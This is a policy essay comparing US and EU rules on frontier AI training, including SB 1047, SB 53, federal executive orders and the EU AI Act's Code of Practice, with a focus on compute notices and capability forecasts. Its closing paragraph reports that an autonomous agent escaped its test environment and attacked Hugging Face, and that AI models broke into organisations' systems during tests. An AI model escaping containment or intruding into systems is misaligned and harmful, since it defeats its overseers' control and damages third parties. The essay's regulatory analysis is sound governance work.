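Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

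He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He did not single out the duties before training, but his criticisms still count against them. Before a training run, a developer may not know who will use the model or for what. A rule that depends on the setting in which a model is used therefore cannot apply until someone has chosen one.

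Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This request for better forecasting is in tension with his complaint about computing power, since the simplest forecasts extrapolate from computing power. His point about small models is stronger. A $100 million threshold would not have covered a cheap model trained to design pathogens, whereas Executive Order 14110 had a separate, much lower threshold for biological models.

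### SB 53 and the published framework

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act). It took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

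SB 53 imposes no duty on a developer that is triggered by an upcoming training run. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets three main duties, each with its own timing.

A "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework at all times. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

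A developer must also publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. The law defines such a risk as one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

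The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law applies to companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company preparing its first such run is therefore not yet a frontier developer, regardless of how much money it has, and may not have a framework in place. A company already covered by the law will have one when it plans its next run.

SB 53 can still make some of a developer's promises about training legally binding. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so if the framework commits it to forecasting a model's capabilities before each training run, skipping the forecast would break state law. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) explains. But the developer decides whether to make the promise, and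 can later withdraw it if it publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

Suppose a large developer starts a training run in March, begins using the model internally in August and releases it in November. The proposed federal rule would have required the developer to tell the Commerce Department about the run by 15 January. SB 1047 as introduced would have required a safety determination, or a full set of safeguards, before training began. The version that passed would have required a protocol before training and a risk assessment before internal use. SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover the decision to use the model extensively within the company, but it requires no report on that particular model until its release in November, unless a quarterly summary covers its internal use.

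New York has also passed a law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News. Registration identifies developers to the state but doesn't involve forecasting what their next models will do.

### Washington's turn to voluntary review

Since 2025 the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation and focused on the period just before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement as stopping short of licensing or mandatory clearance.

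The order could hardly apply before training, because the models it covers are determined by classified benchmarking of their skill at cyber operations.

Most of the federal bills, including the FRONTIER Act, also focus on release. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. The exception is the Ban Superintelligence Act, which provides for laboratory permits.

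The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty before training or at any other time. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

| Instrument | Status | Duty before training | Duty before release | Penalty |
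|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | Order rescinded January 2025; rule not final in November 2024 | Report planned runs | Report results of any red-team tests | None set in the proposed rule |
| SB 1047 as introduced | Amended | Determine that the model will be safe, or adopt safeguards and refrain if the risk is unreasonable | Test the model; do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% |
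| SB 1047 as passed | Vetoed September 2024 | Security, shutdown capability and a published protocol | Assess the risk, also before most internal use | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None triggered by a planned run | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | Civil penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | None | Voluntary government review | None for declining |

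### The case for disclosure without permission

SB 53's supporters can make a good case that governments should learn more before they try to decide which models are safe. In the law's findings, the legislature endorsed the principles of the expert group on frontier AI policy that reported to Newsom in 2025. It found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary to give the government and the public accurate information.

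Disclosure also suits a government that does not yet have the expertise to judge a safety case. Officials can build that expertise from the reports, by comparing companies' thresholds and learning from incidents, before they are asked to approve or refuse a training run. The legislature can add stricter rules once there is evidence about which ones would help.

Disclosure can also change what companies do, because a company that has published a threshold will find it harder to quietly ignore it when a profitable model crosses it. SB 53 reinforces this by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting whistleblowers. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Complying adds relatively little work for the companies, because much of what they must publish resembles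 what the leading ones were already producing.

A reporting requirement does not stop a company from going ahead after it discloses a serious risk. California would then have to rely on the company's own framework, other laws or public pressure. The Congressional Research Service also warns that reporting to the government would create a central store of sensitive details about models, which would attract attackers. Both problems would be more serious before training, when the plans are commercially valuable and officials have less evidence to act on.

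But the argument for disclosure is not a reason to wait until release. Notice of a planned run would also give the government information without requiring companies to get permission, and it would arrive while there was still time to prepare. Giving notice would not take much work. Commerce estimated in the Federal Register that its rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies reporting for the first time, and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. A forecast would take more work than a notice, but a company planning a run on this scale has usually trained the smaller models it would need to make one.

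SB 53 gives officials only the test results at release. Requiring forecasts would also give them a record of predictions to check against those results.

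## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require before training

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a developer planning a large enough training run to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission expects developers to work out before training starts whether a run is large enough. This duty to notify is much like one the United States dropped in January 2025. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers also forecast when their models will reach more dangerous levels of ability. But neither the Act nor the Code requires a full risk assessment of a particular model before its training run.

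### Which runs a developer must report

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and SB 1047. Some critics object to this threshold. The Commission can change it without new legislation and can also designate models that fall below it.

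Article 52(1) requires a developer to notify the European Commission "without delay", and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text marks no changes to this article.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112* reproduces the lawmakers' explanation that a developer can tell before training ends whether its model will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance. Early notice helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prepare for a model's arrival and start talking to its developer. The lawmakers thought early notice especially important for open-source models, because the rules may be harder to enforce once anyone can download the weights.

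In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they allocate compute before then. If the estimate meets the 10^25 threshold, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they should keep track of their actual and expected compute in case the total later exceeds the threshold.

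The notice can be very short. It should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer arrived at it. It doesn't have to describe the model's likely abilities, its risks or the security of its weights.

The two weeks start when the developer knows, not when training begins. A company that settles its compute budget in December for a training run in March should notify the Commission in December or early January. A company that finishes its estimate on a Monday and starts training on Tuesday could send its notice nearly two weeks into the run, although "without delay" suggests it shouldn't wait that long. Either company can start training without waiting for a reply.

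The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that skipped the estimate could argue that Article 52 requires it to report only what it knows, but this would be a weak defence if the company had reserved thousands of chips for months. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* listed no newer guidelines on general-purpose models in August 2026.

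### Estimating the compute of a run that has not happened

The European Commission describes two ways to make the estimate. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is their planned running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak number of operations per second, and U is the share of that peak the developer expects to achieve. Suppose a company plans to use 20,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and expects to achieve 40% of that peak. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds, so the run would take about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold.

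The second method starts from the model's design. For many large language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would also need about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The compute total must include the main run, planned post-training and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 training examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. The developer can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, for a distilled model, the compute that went into the model it learned from.

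An estimate may be wrong by up to 30%, so a company that expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.17 × 10^25 and cross the threshold even if it estimated carefully. This is one reason the Commission wants it to keep monitoring.

Forecasting compute is much easier than forecasting capabilities or harm, because the developer chooses most of the numbers in the formula and can check the rest against its last training run.

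### When a developer forecasts what the model will be able to do

A developer whose training run will pass the threshold can argue that its model should be exempt because it won't have the abilities of the most advanced models. A developer that argues this before or during training has to predict how the model will perform. The European Commission asks for "actual or forecasted benchmark results" and gives scaling analyses, the fitted curves that METR's template also uses, as an example of how to obtain them. The Commission strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

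The developer has to prove its case and cannot rely on safeguards it plans to add, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The developer must also keep following the rules while the Commission considers the request. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

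Like the exemption in the original SB 1047, this procedure is of little use to a company at the frontier. Such a company has no grounds to contest its classification, so it never has to submit the forecast. The Commission will therefore tend to receive forecasts for the models it is least worried about.

### What the Act requires of the riskiest models

The main duties for models with systemic risk are in Article 55. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, which reproduces the text, a developer must:

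- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

The second duty covers risks that arise during training, because training is part of development. But the article sets no deadline for the developer to finish an assessment.

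The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, not with earlier, smaller experiments. From then on, the developer should assess risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. Starting the run is surely a key decision, but the developer makes it before the lifecycle begins. Later training by the same developer is part of the same lifecycle, so a large new round of reinforcement learning would not require a new notice.

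The Commission also writes that the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition for systemic risk. If that means when its compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the 60-day run above would come under Article 55 on about its fifteenth day, which doesn't fit well with a duty to assess the model from the start of the run. Either way, of these duties, only the duty to notify clearly applies before training.

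IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission's guidelines accordingly address companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the EU market. A company that trained a very capable model purely for research might have no obligations to the Commission.

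Internal use is harder to classify. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier developer cannot assume that a model it uses only in-house falls outside the Act. However, if it used the model only in California, it could argue that the model had never been placed on the EU market.

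### The forecast in the Code

Developers can use the Code's safety chapter to meet their duties under Article 55. Its chairs wrote it assuming that only about five to 15 companies would need it. Every signatory must adopt a safety framework, which under Measure 1.1 must include a forecast of when one of its models will exceed the highest systemic risk tier that any of them has already reached.

A signatory needs at least four such forecasts. In the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, Measure 4.1 requires tiers for four named risks:

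- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

For each systemic risk, the developer must define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so there is always a tier left to forecast.

Suppose a company's best model has reached the second of three tiers for cyberattacks. In its framework, the company might estimate a 30% chance that one of its models will exceed that tier by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. It would have to state its assumptions, such as that its training budget will triple each year, and explain how far the dates would move if those assumptions were wrong.

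The company has to keep the forecast up to date. At least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, it must review whether its framework suits the models it expects to develop over the following year. It must also use its "best efforts" to gather evidence from released models that is relevant to its timelines. But Measure 1.1 sets no standard of accuracy, and a company could comply by giving a very wide range of dates, as long as it justified the range.

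Under Measure 3.1, signatories must also gather information that is not tied to one model when they analyse a risk. The measure suggests eight methods, including literature reviews, interviews with experts, and forecasts of general trends, such as how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient or how much compute developers will use. Companies can choose among these methods, so the measure does not require a forecast.

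Measure 7.3 comes closest to requiring a forecast of the next model. When a signatory places a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that broadly describes its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The report must also outline how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capabilities and behaviour, and which new safeguards the company intends to introduce. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

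Officials can therefore learn something about a model's successor from a report on the current model before the successor's training starts. This depends on the company's schedule, because the measure ties the report to the current model's release. A company that began training a successor in May and released its current model in June could first describe the successor a month into the training run.

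Measure 6.1 also requires signatories to consider the "current and expected capabilities" of their models when deciding which attackers their security must keep out. A company that expects its next model to be much more useful for cyberattacks should plan to protect it from theft by more capable attackers. It can add these protections in stages as the model improves, so they don't all have to be in place when training starts.

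### Tests during training and the decision to proceed

Once training has started, Measure 1.2 requires the company to run lighter tests at trigger points that it has chosen and justified in its framework. For example, the company might run a set of automated cyber tests each time the model uses another 20% of its planned compute, and again when the model first gets access to the internet. These tests don't have to meet the Code's full standard for model evaluations. If the results are worrying, the company must investigate more deeply or carry out a full assessment.

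In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, adds safeguards and starts again. Measure 1.2 requires the company to do this, at a minimum, before placing the model on the market. The company can reuse earlier work that still applies, but the measure does not require it to complete the assessment before training.

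Measure 4.1 requires the company to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities the model may gain after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything it can do, and safeguards that people may get around. It must also take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company's last three assessments had underestimated its models, it would have to set a wider margin for the fourth. This gives companies a reason to keep a record of their predictions.

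According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed with the development, sale or use of a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must take appropriate measures before proceeding.

Because the measure refers to foreseeable risk, a company may have to act before a model in training reaches a dangerous tier. Suppose a model halfway through training is still below such a tier, but its scores are rising quickly enough to reach it within two weeks, and the company's security is not good enough for a model in that tier. The company has to improve its security or otherwise make the risk acceptable before it continues training. That could mean pausing the run, although the measure does not list a pause among its examples.

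It is less clear whether Measure 4.2 could stop a run from starting. On a broad reading, starting a run counts as proceeding with development, so a company that foresaw an unacceptable risk would have to deal with it first. The Code's recitals support this reading because they contain a request that companies interpret the measures in light of their purpose. On a narrow reading, the measure applies only to the risks of an existing model, and no model exists before the run. The narrow reading fits better with the timing in Measure 1.2, under which the company would not yet have had to make the assessment whose results it would need to apply.

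Even on the broad reading, the company judges the risks itself. The AI Office learns how the company decided to proceed when it receives the report due at release, which may be months after training has finished.

### A calendar for one model

To see how the deadlines apply, suppose a company that has just signed the Code finishes estimating its planned model's training compute on 1 March 2027 and finds that it will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The company starts training on 22 March and releases the model in the EU on 1 October.

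| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company learns that the run will pass the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 22 March | Training starts |
| 12 April | Last day to confirm the safety framework, including the timeline forecasts |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the framework, if the company confirmed it on 12 April |
| 1 October | Release; the company must have finished its full risk assessment, and its report on the model is due |
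| 22 October | Last day for the complete report, if the AI Office accepts a delay and the company has sent an interim one |

The Code gives a company four weeks after notifying the Commission to confirm its framework, meaning to approve it under the company's own procedures. A company that notified the Commission on 2 March would have to confirm its framework by 30 March. The Code also sets a deadline of two weeks before release, but the four-week limit comes first in this example, so notifying earlier would bring the confirmation deadline forward.

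In this example, the company can train for three weeks before it has to finish its forecasts. A week before training starts, the Commission knows only how much compute the run will use and how the company calculated that figure. A company that already has a framework from an earlier model should have forecasts before it plans the new run.

The interim report must contain the company's reasons for finding the risks acceptable and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The company can leave the plans for future models required by Measure 7.3 until the complete version.

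### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act, without adding to them. The European Commission promises to focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and expects to trust them more because it will know what they are doing. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties that chapter covers.

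Once the EU adopts harmonised technical standards, a company that follows them will get a legal presumption that it complies with the duties those standards cover. Following the Code does not create that presumption.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify the Commission under Article 52 and meet every duty in Article 55. It must show that it has other adequate means of complying and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that companies outside the Code may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

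Only the Code calls for a forecast of when models will reach the next tier. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate risk, but does not mention timelines. A non-signatory could leave out the forecast and argue that its other measures were enough, though it would probably have to explain the omission. The Commission can approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Even then, Article 55 lets companies that do not adhere to the Code show compliance by other adequate means.

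### The Commission's powers and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It still expected developers who were already planning or training a model with systemic risk for the EU market to notify it within two weeks of that date. Developers whose models were on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

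Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a developer to add safeguards or recall a model from the market. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By comparison, the maximum under SB 1047 for a first violation involving the cheapest covered model would have been roughly $10 million.

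The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must first let the developer respond. When it sets the amount, the Commission must consider commitments made under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

A developer that fails to report a qualifying run risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. A company does not break the Act merely because a good-faith forecast proves wrong. For example, it might predict that its models will stay below a tier until 2029, and then one crosses it in 2027. But if the Commission formally requested the analysis behind the 2029 date, the company could be fined for knowingly supplying a misleading version.

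Under these provisions, the Commission cannot approve or refuse a training run when it receives a notice. It can reject a developer's claim that a model lacks systemic risk, but that decision only determines which rules apply to the model. The developer can continue training while the Commission decides.

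## How the EU forecasting duty was drafted and how it is being applied

An earlier draft of the Code would have required more forecasting than the final text does. The Code went through three drafts, in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline.

Several of the people who led the drafting had already written about regulating frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marta Ziosi, the first author of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. Markus Anderljung, who had argued in 2023 that governments might eventually need to license the development of models, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions,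 the first draft 354 and the second 336. Much of the early argument was about copyright and which risks belonged on the list.

### From every tier to the next one

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) contained the broadest version of the forecasting duty. Measure 4.4 called for best-effort estimates of when a company would reach each risk tier it had not yet reached, with intermediate milestones. Measure 10.11 called for model evaluations designed to support those forecasts. The final text calls only for an estimate of when a company will exceed the highest tier that any of its models has already reached.

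Suppose a company defines four tiers for each of the Code's four named risks, and its best model is in the first tier for all of them. Under the second draft, it would have had to set milestones and estimate 12 dates, three for each risk, whereas the final Code requires it to estimate only four dates.

The eight missing dates are for the most dangerous tiers, where a government would benefit most from years of notice. They are also the hardest for a company to estimate, because they depend on budgets, algorithms and training methods that don't exist yet. This made it reasonable to narrow the duty, since a company asked for all 12 dates might have put real work into the first four and guessed the rest.

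The loss of the milestones matters more. A forecast that a model will cross the next cyber tier in late 2028 gives officials little to check until then. If the company had also predicted that a model would complete a particular set of hacking tasks by the end of 2026, officials could have seen two years earlier that progress was ahead of the forecast. The final Code makes companies explain their assumptions, and officials can check some of those, such as growth in the training budget, but a company can predict its budget correctly and still misjudge the capabilities that the training will produce.

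### Why the drafters dropped numerical targets

In the second draft, each commitment set out a general promise, measures described how to carry it out, and key performance indicators (KPIs), some of them numerical, would show whether a company had done so. The chairs called the KPIs preliminary and asked for comments. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), they removed all the KPIs and told readers not to expect any in the final version. They said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the Code, and had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

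Proportionality was another drafting principle. The chairs defined a proportionate measure as one that is suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it, and not excessively burdensome. A forecast of dates is clearly not excessively burdensome, since a few people can produce one from information the company already has. It is suitable only if someone acts differently after reading it.

A numerical target for forecast accuracy would probably have worked badly. A company might cross only one or two tiers in a year, so the AI Office would have needed many years of results to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. Companies would also have had a reason to define tiers whose dates were easy to predict. It would have been more useful to set requirements for the forecasting process. For example, the Code could have required companies to score their old forecasts every year and publish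 the results, and officials could have checked immediately whether they had done so.

The chairs also cut an example from their drafting principles. In the second draft, they had suggested "if-then" requirements, under which a company whose model had capability X would adopt safeguards Y and track them with indicators Z. Forecasts are important for such a rule because safeguards can take longer to build than a model takes to train, so a company that waits for X to appear may be too late with Y. The third draft keeps the broader principle that measures should be stricter for higher tiers of risk.

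### How assessment during development changed

The drafters kept the idea that companies should assess risk while they are still building a model, but changed where it appeared in the Code. The second draft had a separate commitment to assess and mitigate risk "along the model lifecycle". The third draft added "including during model development" to that commitment's title. Companies would promise to start assessing risk during development and to do so at appropriate points throughout the lifecycle, "in particular before making the model available on the market". The final Code puts this duty in the commitment on safety frameworks, as the lighter tests at trigger points and the full assessment before release.

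| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments for models with systemic risk | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| KPIs | Preliminary | None | None |
| Assessment during development | Part of a commitment on the lifecycle | Named in the title of that commitment | Part of the commitment on frameworks |
| Decision to proceed | A commitment on development and deployment decisions | A comparison with preset criteria informs the decision | The company proceeds only if the risks are acceptable |

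The number of commitments fell partly because the drafters merged several, so the drop overstates how much they cut. For instance, the second draft had a separate commitment on collecting evidence, which took up about eight of the roughly nine pages on risk assessment. The third draft covered much the same subject under risk analysis, where companies promised to use model evaluations and information that doesn't depend on a particular model. The final Code keeps forecasts of general trends as one optional source of such information.

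Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table shows a requirement that became firmer. Under the third draft, companies would have compared a model's risks with criteria they had set in advance, and used the comparison "to inform the decision" about whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. That wording would have let a company continue even after finding that the risk was too high. The draft left the details to more specific measures, which could have been stricter than the commitment, but the final wording leaves less room for doubt. Overall, the drafters reduced what companies must predict, but stated more plainly what they must do once they foresee an unacceptable risk.

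### Who has to forecast

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting duty. Many of the other signatories, such as the image-generation and writing companies and small European developers, are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the chapter places no duties on them for now. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

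Companies give their frameworks, including the forecasts, to the AI Office, but outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes it. In July 2026, days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, OpenAI publicly described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (reported in Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account can show that a company has a process, but to judge a forecast, readers would also need the dates, the probabilities and the definition of each tier.

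### The proposal to pool forecasts

The signatories meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to keep companies from applying the Code in incompatible ways. On 27 March 2026 it discussed forecasting with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts and practised forecasters predict events. One idea was to collect anonymous forecasts from companies once or twice a year and combine them into an overview of the whole industry.

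Pooling companies' forecasts would help governments prepare for threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. A government needs to know when any company will have a dangerous model, but each company can only guess at its rivals' plans. Anonymity would also let companies be franker about plans that would interest competitors and investors.

Before their forecasts could be pooled, the companies would have to forecast the same event, such as the first model that can break into a specified type of well-defended network without human help. Each signatory defines its own tiers, so one company's second tier may be another's third, and an average of the dates they forecast for a given tier would mean very little.

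Even then, the average could mislead. Suppose four companies each give a 30% chance that one of their own models will reach the common threshold by the end of 2027. The average is 30%. But a government wants the chance that at least one of them gets there. If the four outcomes were independent, that would be:

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁴ = 0.76, or 76%

The companies' outcomes aren't independent, because the companies use similar chips and methods and hire each other's staff. If they always succeeded or failed together, the answer would be 30%. The true figure is probably somewhere between that and the figure for independent outcomes, but four anonymous numbers aren't enough to work out where. It would be simpler to also ask each company when *any* developer will reach the threshold. The answers would also cover developers outside the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek, though only through their rivals'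 guesses.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. The Code requires a company to consider the accuracy of its past assessments when it sets a safety margin, but the AI Office can't check an individual company's record in an anonymous pool. With perhaps half a dozen companies taking part, the pool may not be very anonymous either. A company could keep a named forecast in its framework and contribute a separate one to the pool, but it might just copy the pooled forecast into its framework, since the Code lets companies draw on joint forecasts. The organisers could reduce copying by collecting every company's estimate before showing anyone the result.

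A pool that reports once or twice a year would also do little to help a company deciding in May whether to start a training run in June, particularly if the last round was in December.

If pooling works, it may raise the standard for every signatory to the Code. In the recitals of the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Once its competitors were using a tested method, a company would find it harder to defend relying on a few managers' guesses.

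At the GPAI Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how companies could study the use of released models to help assess risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That account does not list pooled forecasts among the topics. Studying how models are used could still improve forecasts indirectly, because a company that sees what people manage to do with its current model can better predict what they would do with a stronger one.

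### When a rival gets there first

The July meeting also covered "marginal-risk" clauses, the parts of a company's framework that set out what it may do if a competitor releases a potentially unsafe system. The company might argue that going ahead with a more capable model would add little danger because the danger already exists. According to CADE, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and that it published its report of the meeting on 3 August.

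Forecasts could make these clauses easier to abuse. Suppose the pool puts an 80% chance on some company crossing the cyber tier within a year. A developer with weak security could cite that number to argue that its own run would make little difference. If every developer in the pool reasoned the same way, the forecast would help bring about what it predicted. The clauses in the July discussion concerned systems that competitors were actually deploying, and the AI Office should hold companies to that, because a prediction that a rival will soon be reckless is much weaker evidence than a reckless release.

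### Who inside the company answers for a forecast

A forecast can also fail because the person who makes it wants the training run to go ahead. Commitment 8 of the Code addresses this problem in general terms, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment in detail. Companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must describe the allocation in the same framework that contains their forecasts, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

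Applied to forecasts, this would mean that the research director who wants a bigger model shouldn't be the only person to estimate how dangerous it will be. Someone else with access to the small trial models, and enough computing power to test them, should be able to check the estimate. The report doesn't make this recommendation itself, because it focuses on responsibilities and doesn't cover forecasting methods.

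The report interprets Commitment 8 by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose, and considers the principle that EU law should have practical effect. The same method would not settle whether Measure 4.2 can stop a training run from starting, because that measure's purpose and the surrounding text support different answers. The Commission could make its own position clear in a page of guidance.

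### The first enforcement steps

The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as the EU's first step in enforcing the Act.

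According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. One covered model safety and security, independent external evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that they included Chinese companies and that officials were reviewing the replies.

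Such a request comes before any formal investigation and does not mean a company has broken the law. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

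The subjects the Commission has made public do not include forecasts of risk tiers, but it could ask for these forecasts as part of the evidence that a company is assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Commission could usefully request every version of a company's forecast since the company signed the Code, with the date and reasons for each change. Officials could then see whether the company had moved the forecast dates when the evidence changed or only after a model had crossed the tier.

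The Commission had more urgent incidents to ask about. In mid-July, an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models had left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission was in close contact with both companies.

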